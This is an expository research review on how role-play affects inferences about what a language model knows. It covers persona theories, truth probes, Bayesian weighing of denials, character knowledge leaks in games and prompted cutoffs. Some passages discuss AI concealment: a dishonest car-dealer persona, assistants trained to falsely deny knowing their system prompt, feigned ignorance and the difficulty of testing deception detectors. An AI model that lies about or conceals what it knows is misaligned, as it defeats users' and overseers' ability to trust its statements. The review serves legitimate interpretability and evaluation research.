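# Inferring what a language model knows from what its characters assert or deny

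## Characters, networks and evidence of knowledge

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on the preceding text and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A single network can write as many different speakers. A chat model normally writes as an assistant, who will say that the Earth orbits the Sun. If the model is told to speak as Aristotle, its weights stay the same, but the character it writes will deny this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with this example.

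Nobody would conclude from the second answer that the network lacks information about modern astronomy. It is harder to tell what information the network holds when an assistant says it has none about some political event, or when a simulated historian gives an exact date for an obscure battle, because the speaker's statement is the only evidence available.

The network, or model, is the trained system whose weights produce all the text, and a character, or persona, is a speaker it writes as. Encoded knowledge is information in the weights that some test can recover, whether or not the current character states it.

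### How a network comes to speak as someone

Developers first train the network on a vast body of text, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the trained network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as the conditional probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

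Predicting text well requires knowing facts about the world, who is speaking, and what that speaker has found out. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that the network behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed at this early stage of training. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has long wanted the same job. To keep such a story consistent, the network has to keep track of what David wants while writing Linda as someone who doesn't know about it. The network therefore already has information that one of its characters lacks, before there is any assistant character.

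A base model is a network trained only on prediction. It has no fixed speaker, but a prompt can supply one. As Shanahan and colleagues describe it, the usual prompt starts with a preamble that announces a dialogue and describes one of the participants, followed by some sample dialogue and then the user's text. The most plausible continuation is whatever someone who fits the description would say next. Marks and colleagues cite an early prompt of this kind that consisted of fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully.

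Post-training makes that speaker the default. Developers train the network on further dialogues, adjusting its weights to favour helpful and accurate replies over inaccurate or harmful ones. The result is the assistant, the character that users of a chat model normally meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of this character, concludes that post-training steers models toward one region of a space of personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". Emotional conversations, among other things, can move a model out of that region.

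An operator can also replace the default with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. For their historical figures, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote system prompts that specified the figure's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Under these prompts Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, stayed in character on every question about who it was. The limits of knowledge matter for evidence because they make ignorance one of the character's traits. Ignorance is feigned when the network has a fact but the character denies knowing it because the role or the training calls for a denial.

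### Role-play, simulators and persona selection

Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to keep using words like "believes" and "wants" about chat systems without taking them literally. A theatregoer can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he took him for Claudius, without thinking the actor made the mistake. In the same way, the character in a dialogue can have beliefs and intentions while the network has none. On their view there is also no real speaker underneath, because it is "role play all the way down". A user who talks a chatbot into making threats has brought out another character that the training text made possible, not the network's own opinion.

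They borrow a second analogy from the writer Janus, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* treats the network as a simulator and the characters as the simulacra it generates. Unlike an actor, who studies one part in advance, the network maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new token narrows that range.

The game of twenty questions shows the difference. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After a while the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has the software regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which also fits. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it had never settled on an object. "I was thinking of a teapot" was therefore a confabulation: a specific and fluent statement that no reliably encoded information supports.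 (They add that a system with a hidden monologue could write an object down at the start and stick to it. Many current models do reason in text before they answer, so the demonstration works less generally than it did in 2023.)

Shanahan and colleagues also observe that the simulator has at least the combined capacities of its characters. This sets a lower bound on what the network knows. If one character can state a fact reliably and better than chance, the network encodes that fact, however many other characters deny it. The network may also encode facts that no observed character has stated, because the observer may never have called up a character that would state them. Their argument concerns base models, and they say the effect of post-training on it is unclear.

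Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, discussed that gap in February 2026. Under their persona selection model, the network learns to simulate many characters during prediction training, and post-training then refines the network's model of one of them, the assistant. They compare the network to an author, and they treat each training example as evidence of what sort of character the assistant must be to give that reply to that question.

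Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model then began giving 38 as the number of US states, although the training had not covered American geography. On the persona selection account, the old bird names made it more likely that the assistant was someone living in the nineteenth century, who would say 38. On this reading, the false answer reflects a change of character, and the weights may well still contain the current number of states.

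Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, compare the two accounts and treat persona selection as a mechanistic version of the simulator view. Shanahan and colleagues mainly recommend a way of describing what a chatbot does, while Marks and colleagues claim that the network contains representations of characters and that these cause its behaviour. Marks and colleagues can point to experiments in which researchers altered such representations and the assistant's manner changed accordingly. Their account is therefore easier to test, and it gives a reason to look inside the network when a character's words don't show what the model knows.

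The account's proposers leave open how much of a model's behaviour it covers. At one extreme, the network is a neutral engine and every goal belongs to a character. At the other, the network has purposes of its own and the assistant is a mask for them, so a false statement could serve an end that no character has. Some of the proposers' evidence counts against a purely neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and had the network continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave each outcome about half the probability. Some of the assistant's preferences had leaked into the user's text. Marks and colleagues think such leakage is compatible with several positions between the extremes, which seems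 right. Changing the speaker may therefore not remove every trace of what post-training taught the assistant.

### Whether the belief belongs to the network or the character

A language model may say that the Earth moves when it plays the assistant and that the Earth stands still when it plays Aristotle, which raises the question of which claim the model believes. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from a deliberately weak notion called quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Having quasi-beliefs does not imply having a mind. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

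Chalmers then asks what has the quasi-beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog essay that quotes the paper at length, retraces his reasoning. The weights are a poor candidate because they are only numbers until a machine runs them. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because providers spread one conversation over many machines and serve many conversations on each. Chalmers next considers a virtual instance, one running copy of the model that may move between machines. He rejects it because a provider can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. This leaves the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step takes over the conversation so far from the one before. On this view, a quasi-belief belongs to something that exists within one conversation, not to the network as a whole or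 to a character in the abstract.

The essay objects that a user can reverse these quasi-beliefs with a single instruction. If told to play a villain, the same thread expresses the opposite values in its next line. The essay doubts that a state so easily displaced should be called a psychological state. This objection counts against treating quasi-beliefs as lasting traits, but it counts much less against an inquiry into encoded knowledge, which by definition stays in the weights when the character changes.

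Chalmers also resists the idea that the assistant is one role among many. In an online exchange reproduced in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he holds that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, one of the three proposers of persona selection, replied with a transcript in which a speaker labelled John F. Kennedy gives his birth year as 1917. Lindsey asked why only one of the two characters counts as role-play, since the network produces Kennedy's line by the same process as the assistant's. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* sides partly with Chalmers. A simulated Kennedy cannot sign a cheque, and fluency in every common programming language hardly fits a 1960s president, whereas a network that takes itself to be an AI assistant encounters the users and code interpreters it would expect. If so, experience has some chance of correcting the assistant's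 statements about itself, but almost no chance of correcting Kennedy's. The developer still freely chooses much about the assistant, including its name.

Philosophers disagree about whether the characters themselves have beliefs. Jonathan Birch regards the lasting character as an illusion, because successive replies may come from data centres in different cities with only a transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that this looks for the character in the wrong place, since characters arise in the exchange between user and network. If crediting a character with beliefs is the most efficient way to predict how the conversation will go, then on one respectable theory of mind the character has those beliefs. They defend this as plausible but not proven. A less demanding view, in *Fictionalism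 about Personas*, is that personas are fictional characters that the model generates and that talk of their beliefs is a tool for prediction.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested part of the dispute experimentally. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked a language model for 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 outputs depend on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable language models, and were much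 less accurate for weaker ones.

This is decent evidence that something stable lies behind a capable model's answers. But the 16 prompts varied the form of the question and the stakes while keeping the speaker fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the same number would fit both Aristotle's answers and the assistant's. Smolin and Wilder also let a model begin reasoning about a case, split the run into separate branches, and measured the belief in each. Beliefs shifted during the reasoning, so Smolin and Wilder think it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one running instance rather than to the base model.

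"The network encodes p" is a claim about what tests can recover, so an observer can make it without settling these questions. It can be true even when the character in the current conversation believes, or quasi-believes, that p is false.

### Four senses of "the model knows"

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" can lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. A claim that a model knows a fact is also hard to test, because the writer may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different test.

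In the plainest sense, a language model knows a fact if it gives that fact when asked. This sense is the easiest to check, and it depends most on which character is answering.

A model may also rank the fact above its alternatives. The network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so an observer who can see these probabilities can compare them for several candidate answers. Suppose a character replies "I don't know" with probability 0.9, gives the correct year with probability 0.05, and gives each of the wrong years with a probability below 0.001. A user will usually see the denial, but the correct year still ranks above every wrong one. Researchers have based a formal measure of hidden knowledge on such comparisons.

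In the third sense, a probe can read the fact from the network's internal state. The network passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the token into a long list of numbers called activations. The activations depend on the weights and on all the text so far, and the network computes its next-token probabilities from them. Individual activations may mean nothing to a human reader.

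A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a list of the network's activations as input. To build one for truth, researchers collect statements they already know to be true or false, run each through the network and save the activations from one layer at the last token. They then look for multipliers, one for each activation, that make the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. The score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is the list of multipliers and b is a constant. The standard formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this score into a probability of "true".

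Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, with w = (1.5, −0.2) and b = −0.5. A statement with activations (2.0, 0.5) scores 3.0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 2.4, which converts to a probability of about 0.92. A statement with activations (−1.0, 0.7) scores −2.14, or about 0.11. The multipliers w can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activations. This arrow is the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

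Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset and chose which layers to read by testing the probes on kinds of statement they had not seen. Chat formatting shifts all the raw scores together, so the researchers compared differences between scores. They also rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

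A good score on new statements shows that the activations carry information that separates true from false, but not what that information is. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that a probe may be tracking something close to truth, such as a statement's coherence or its likelihood of appearing in text. The network also may not use the signal when it writes, but they cite reassuring work by Li and colleagues (2023), who made a model's answers more truthful by pushing activations along such a direction. Philosophers have asked for more before they would speak of belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

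Finally, a model may use the fact in later reasoning. One can test this by asking a question that doesn't mention the fact but whose answer depends on it. For example, to find out whether a network uses the fact that the Earth moves, one could ask why nearby stars seem to shift against distant ones over half a year. Sturgeon and colleagues ran tests like this. They also ran a challenge test, in which they presented a claim as the model's own, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded whether the model continued to assert it.

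The four tests can disagree. When Sturgeon and colleagues used only a prompt to set up a historical character, the character's statements changed a lot but the probe readings changed little. A claim that a model knows something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test.

### How much a statement is worth

The step from a statement to the network's knowledge follows Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

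posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | encoded) / P(statement | not encoded)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 80%. The prior odds are the observer's odds, before the character speaks, that the network encodes the fact, and the posterior odds are the observer's odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this statement if the network encodes the fact divided by its probability if the network does not. The role enters the calculation through these two probabilities, since both are conditional on the character, its instructions and its training.

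The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and every row starts from even odds.

| Statement | Probability if encoded | Probability if not encoded | Likelihood ratio | Probability of encoding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct and specific date | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | about 99% |
| A denial by a character told to be ignorant | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | about 49% |
| A denial by an assistant with no reason to hide anything | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 12.5% |

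The date is strong evidence, at 80 to 1, almost entirely because the guessing baseline is only 0.01. This baseline is the probability of a correct statement if the network lacked the information. It is much higher for a yes-or-no question, where a correct answer, at 0.95 against 0.5, raises the probability that the network has the information only to about 66%. Five correct answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions about the same event would raise it to 96%, but asking one question five times would not, because the network could repeat a lucky guess. The baseline is also higher when the conversation has already revealed part of the answer.

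Strong evidence can still leave an unlikely hypothesis in doubt. If the date concerns a private matter that rarely appears in public text, the observer might start at odds of 1 to 99. The same correct date would then raise the probability to about 45%.

In the second row, the denial is almost no evidence about whether the network has the fact, because a character instructed to be ignorant will deny knowing it either way. A model playing Darwin, for example, denies knowing about DNA. The small gap between 0.95 and 0.99 allows for occasional slips out of role.

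An assistant with nothing to hide would usually share the information if the network had it, so a denial lowers the probability that the network has it to one in eight. The probability of a denial when the network lacks the information is set at 0.7, well short of 1, because such a network sometimes produces a made-up answer instead.

The two denials may have identical wording, so the observer needs to know the character's instructions and training to tell them apart. With a commercial assistant, the observer often lacks that knowledge. If the observer thinks the developer is equally likely to have trained the assistant to deny this subject or not, averaging the second and third rows gives 0.525 against 0.845, and the probability falls to about 38%. That may be too low, because the average treats the developer's decision as unrelated to what the network holds, and a developer has more reason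 to train a denial of something the network would otherwise say.

### Why a false statement is ambiguous

Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may share the mistake, or may be using the line for another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. The sentence is the same in each case. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they think the second explanation is the likely one, meaning that the network does not have the right number either.

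A network's false statement may come from the role it is playing, from concealment or from error. When a network plays Aristotle, his mistaken astronomy is part of the role. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate error with a model whose weights were fixed before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. It names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion because the match fell after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has little or no information. They illustrate concealment with a dishonest car dealer, a character that misstates a car's age or mileage to gullible buyers. Berger and Dung discuss the version of this case in which the network's weights contain the true values. A developer can also make an ordinary assistant conceal information, by training it to say that it does not know what is in its system prompt when it does. Marks and colleagues would rather have the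 assistant say that it cannot disclose the contents, because they expect training on the false reply to produce a character that is more willing to lie.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by behaviour. If a network is making things up, regenerating the reply many times should produce answers that differ widely in meaning. If the weights contain a wrong fact, the replies should agree. A deceiver's replies may also agree, but a deceiver has to fit the story to what the listener knows. The car dealer can lie about the car's age only to the buyer who does not know it, and about the mileage only to the buyer who does not know the mileage. A person who plays both buyers in turn will get conflicting accounts.

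These tests narrow the possibilities but do not settle what the network knows. Aristotle's answer is as consistent under regeneration as the answer about France. Changing the speaker distinguishes the two, because the assistant will contradict Aristotle while every present-day character still names France. But a network that has learned to deny something in all its usual roles will look the same as one that never had the information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a related problem for experimenters. Editing the context to find out what a model believes may change the belief, start role-play or give the model a reason to mislead, and it is difficult to tell which has happened.

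All of this also requires the observer to have another way of finding out the truth. Someone who missed the 2022 final would take "France" to be correct and count it as knowledge. The two buyers learn from their conflicting accounts that the dealer has lied, but they need the car's papers to establish its real age. The first row of the table requires someone who can confirm that the date is right, and a truth probe requires statements that people have already sorted into true and false. Such a check may not exist for an unfamiliar model and a disputed subject. Some researchers therefore deliberately train test models to have a known secret or error, so that they can compare a method's result with the right answer.

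## Game characters that repeat what they could not hear

Putting information in the prompt is an easier way to be sure that a language model has it than training a test model. Games with computer-controlled characters already do this. The software keeps a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. It passes this record to a language model that speaks as one character at a time, so the model receives information that its character should not know.

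Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters keep to the limits of their own knowledge. In one scene, a character who does not understand Spanish overhears two mechanics mention, in Spanish, a mirror hidden in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character, played by Google's Gemma-4-31B, replies that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

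### Twin scenes and net use

To measure how often a character names the right object or place by luck, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one pair, a volunteer called Mira Sen is out of earshot when a man called Alex says either that the glove is in the church or that the broom is in the stairwell. A program then checks each reply for the object or place from its own version and for the object or place from the other version. Net use is the share of replies that name their own version's fact minus the share that name the other version's, in percentage points.

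Suppose a character ignores the hidden fact and guesses "church" in 30% of replies, because characters in stories often hide things in churches, and "stairwell" in 10%. These guesses are right more often in the church version and wrong more often in the stairwell version, so right and wrong guesses cancel out overall. Suppose another character uses the hidden fact in 60% of replies and guesses the same way in the rest. The figures below are invented and count only the place.

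| Character | Hidden place | Says "church" | Says "stairwell" | Own place minus twin's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only guesses | church | 30% | 10% | +20 |
| Only guesses | stairwell | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Uses the fact in 60% of replies | church | 72% | 4% | +68 |
| Uses the fact in 60% of replies | stairwell | 12% | 64% | +52 |

The average is 0 for the character that only guesses and 60 for the other, which is exactly how often the second character used the fact. Because net use is an average, we can't tell from it which correct replies were lucky.

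When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B played Mira, she said "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In the twin scene, she reported the broom in the stairwell. Asked out of character whether Mira had heard Alex, the model answered no both times. When Zhang replaced the hidden speech in some scenes with noise of the same form, the replies named the right object or place only 0.3% of the time.

### Which models leak

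Zhang's main tests covered 11 models with published weights and up to 40 billion parameters each. In the first study, the prompt contained a description of the character and a structured record of the scene. Some of the speech was in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and the record left that language off the character's list of languages. The rest was in English and flagged as inaudible to the character.

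Net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. Every model was above 45 in both conditions. For foreign speech, net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and still 52.7 when the companion did not ask for the secret but only whether the character had caught it.

A second study used invented characters, which the models could not have read about. The characters leaked actions they could not see (60.6 points) and private messages (72.0 points). The hidden facts also affected what characters did. Zhang had four models choose between two places to search, and switching the hidden fact from one place to the other made them choose the new place more often, by 49 to 63 points.

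The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they judge what someone else knows. In a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom, a girl puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it while she is away. Participants who knew it was now in a red container put the chance that the girl would look there first at 34%, while those who did not know where it had gone said 23%. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with larger samples and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. The models' error looks far larger than people's, but the comparison is inexact because people estimated a probability and the models made the character's choice.

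Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. Across all four ways of stating the limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 leaked by at most 1.0 point, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by at most 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by at most 9.0. When the character was allowed to know the same content, these models passed it on in about 99% of replies, so they were not simply saying less.

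The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 26.0 points for foreign speech. When Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its leaks fell to 3.0 points, and it still reported everything the character could understand. More reasoning helped most open-weight models much less. Across seven of them, leaks of foreign speech barely changed. Leaks of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because one model, Qwen3.8-27B, dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash's leaks of foreign speech rose from 63 to 89 points when it reasoned.

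Larger models sometimes leaked more. Within the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. The smallest model may have scored low because it understood less of the scene rather than because it was better at keeping secrets.

### Stating a character's limits and keeping to them

Misreading the scene explains only a small part of the leaks. Zhang showed each model the same prompt and asked, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech. Ten of the 11 open-weight models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. The exception, GLM-4.7-Flash, always answered that the character understood. For unheard speech, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often misread the flag. In the scenes that models answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly above the overall figure. Sometimes a character says it can't understand the speech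 and repeats part of it in the same reply, as in "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Earlier work had found a similar gap in questions about short stories. In one story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), Mary picks up a can of crisps at a supermarket, unaware that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-5 was right 98.5% of the time about whether the person in such a story knew the hidden fact, but 64.4% of the time about what the person would do, such as pay for the crisps or report the mould. Guessing would give 50%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a much wider gap in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 99.4% on what the person knew and 28.9% on what the person would do. Reminding the model what the person knew raised the lower score to 63.2%, so much of the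 failure lay in applying what the model could already state.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied where language models fail when inferring what a character believes. Eight models of the time were fairly good at working out who had seen or heard each event. But they struggled to say what a character who had missed something would believe, even when given the correct list of who had perceived each event.

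A character can also keep a secret at one point and reveal it later. In the party game Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each of them gives a clue to show that they know the word, while trying not to reveal it to the odd one out. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) found that GPT-5-mini never gave the word as its clue, but named it in the later discussion in 70% of games. The players had to justify their suspicions, and did so by explaining how the clues fitted the word. The prompt did not warn them that the odd one out could read the discussion, which may account for some of these leaks. Still, anyone who judged GPT-5-mini by its clues alone would have overestimated how well it keeps a secret.

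Studies of activations suggest how a network could hold both a fact and a character's ignorance of it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models stories in which one character, Bob, can or cannot watch another, Carla. When Bob can watch Carla, the network forms an internal marker that links the two. It later uses this marker to look up what Carla did and add it to what Bob believes.

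Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used sentences in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. One part of the activations held the colour for the answer. Another part, active at the point of the question, selected whether the network would report Anna's belief or reality. When Steele and colleagues copied the selecting part from one run into another, the answer switched between belief and reality but did not take its colour from the run they had copied from. A leak could therefore happen when the network selects the wrong one of two things it has available. This is a conjecture, because Zhang measured only text and Steele and colleagues tested only short, simple sentences.

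### The same secret in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in Zhang's first study but at no more than 4 in the second. The two studies used different prompts, so Zhang started from the second study's prompt and replaced one feature at a time with its counterpart from the first.

Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on 96 new scenes. Both layouts included the hidden sentence and marked it as inaudible to the character. For Qwen3.8-27B, the description of the character had the largest effect, raising net use from 9 to 68 points. The models still reported speech that the character could hear, so the changes affected only how they handled the hidden sentence.

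Changing all four features (the general instructions, the character description, the record layout and the question) also affected two proprietary models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four stayed at or below 1.

Someone who saw only Gemma-4-31B's replies in the second study's layout could easily have concluded that the model had never received the secret. Never revealing a fact in one format is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it, and a developer who tests a game character in one format learns little about how it will behave in another.

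### Authors, narrators and filtered views

Zhang suggests that models learn to do this from fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that a character failed to notice, so a network trained on them learns to continue scenes using information the characters lack. If so, a model should use that information about as much when it writes the character's line as the scene's author as when it plays the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech under the author prompt, against 82 and 87 when the same models played the character. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, since any other cause that acts under both prompts would give the same result.

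Net use rose to 95 and 97 points when the models narrated the scene. So in some scenes, the narration revealed a secret that the character had kept.

A model given every character's private information can also make the characters look more capable than they are. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared one model writing both sides of a conversation with two models that were each given only their own character's goals and secrets. Characters achieved their goals more often when one model wrote both sides. In the bargaining scenes, the single model's characters always reached a deal, whereas the separate models' characters tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

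One remedy is to restrict the information the model writes from. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a model first pick out what a character knows and then answer from that alone. In Zhang's version, the model lists what the character can perceive and understand, then replies based on the list. This cut net use by 64.7% on average, but it depends on the model leaving the secret off the list. GLM-4.7-Flash included the secret in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

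A more reliable method is to have the game software remove the secret before the model reads the scene. The software replaces each hidden event with what the character could still observe, for example that Alex seems to be putting something away. In the second study, this lowered average net use from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a similar design for the game Werewolf, in which code withholds the other players' secret roles. With this kind of filter, a character who says it heard nothing is no longer feigning ignorance, because the model has not received the speech either.

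### What a leak or a silence is worth

Zhang's noise test measures how often characters guess the hidden fact, which makes it possible to estimate a rough likelihood ratio. Characters named the fact in 0.3% of replies when noise replaced it in the prompt. Net use was 66.7 points, so they named it in at least 66.7% of replies when it was there. The ratio is above 200, so an observer who started at even odds would be more than 99% confident after a single leak that the network had the fact.

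A reply that doesn't name the fact is much weaker evidence than one that does. For the average open-weight model, such a reply has a probability of at most about 33% if the fact is in the prompt and 99.7% if it is not. That would lower the observer's confidence that the fact is in the prompt from 50% to about 25%. GPT-6 Sol almost never leaks, so such a reply is about equally likely in both cases and barely changes the observer's confidence.

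All of this concerns information in the prompt, not in the weights. No network learned in training that Alex's glove is in the church, so when Mira repeats it, the leak shows only that the network used the sentence in its prompt. If a character reveals a widely known fact, an observer who can't see the prompt can't tell whether the fact came from the prompt or the weights. Leak rates may also differ between the two sources, because a network can copy a sentence from its prompt but has to recall a fact from training.

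Facts in the weights are also harder to test and filter. Zhang could make a twin scene by changing one line, but a researcher would have to alter the network itself to make a twin of a fact in the weights. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives characters from novels only the facts they could know at that point in the story. The characters correctly declined 81.2% of questions beyond their knowledge, compared with 10.0% when the software looked up relevant passages from the whole book. But a model may also have learned the plot in training, and filtering the prompt can't remove that. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found that models often acknowledge that a subject lies outside a character's knowledge and then, in a separate test, have the character answer questions about it from facts in the weights.

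## Models told to ignore everything after a chosen year

Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, so a faithful portrayal of her could not name the 41st US president. A language model playing her may do so anyway, because its weights almost certainly encode that he was George H. W. Bush. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to illustrate its title term, which refers to a prompt that sets two conflicting boundaries, here the character's lifetime and the date of the question. In one reply, Monroe says she doesn't know because she died in 1962, and then names Bush.

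### Dead characters and later presidents

Bai and colleagues had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. They asked each figure to name the president with a given number or in a given year, up to 30 years before or after the figure's death. Out of character, the models answered every question correctly, so the networks contained the facts.

When asked about presidents after their deaths, characters played by Llama-3.1-8B said they didn't know in 18.7% of replies, and those played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 9.6%. The rates for Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-nano were under 3%. In 60% of the Llama replies that denied knowing, the character then gave a name anyway. One simulated Marie Curie said she would ask her husband, then reported that he had told her it was Joe Biden.

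The prompt only told the models to play the person and didn't mention limits of knowledge. A model that answers everything may therefore be treating the role-play as set in the present, a reading Bai and colleagues accept as reasonable. But Llama and Claude did not follow that reading consistently either. Their denials became gradually more common around the year of death.

Linear probes suggest that this happens because Llama encodes only roughly when someone lived, with no exact cutoff for a character to follow. When the prompt asked for information about a person, a probe on Llama's activations could tell with nearly 100% accuracy whether that person was dead. When the prompt told Llama to be the person, accuracy fell to about 85%. Other probes, which classified a given year as before or after the death, were less accurate for years closer to it.

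Playing a role also made Llama's answers less accurate. When it did not deny knowing the answer, its accuracy on presidents fell from 100% to 92%. When asked whether an artwork came out in a given year, it was right 85.0% of the time out of character and 38.6% in character. A probe that estimated the year of a presidential term from Llama's activations had a typical error of 2.6 years out of character and 10.8 years in character. A wrong date from a historical character is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the correct date.

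A stricter prompt gave the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year of the event. Llama then denied knowing about later presidents in about 94% of replies, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell another 6.5 points.

Han and colleagues found that even the newer GPT-5.5 often acknowledged a character's limits without keeping to them. It correctly said that a character would not know of a person or thing 86.9% of the time, but declined concrete questions about that person or thing only 45.2% of the time. Because the questions were multiple-choice, some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. To check, they had the model play the person the question was about and asked for the facts again. GPT-5.5 also answered correctly in that role in 510 of 519 cases.

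### Cutoffs set by a prompt

A prompted cutoff is meant to produce the same pretence without a historical character. The prompt instructs the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on, say, 31 December 2020. This is different from the cutoff date that an assistant reports for itself. Researchers want this to work so that they can test forecasts on past events. A model's predictions of share prices from 2010 to 2015 are little evidence of forecasting skill if its training data covered those prices.

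In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three sets of questions to test whether this instruction works. The success rates below are averages over two wordings of the instruction and three models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

| Set | Questions | Example, with the pretended cutoff | Right answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
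| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In which year will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

For the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chose between a modern answer and an older one, and succeeded if the instruction made it switch to the older one. The semantic scoring was more lenient, because a definition passed if it was at all closer to the old meaning than the model's usual definition. The 70% score therefore probably overstates how often the models gave the old meaning.

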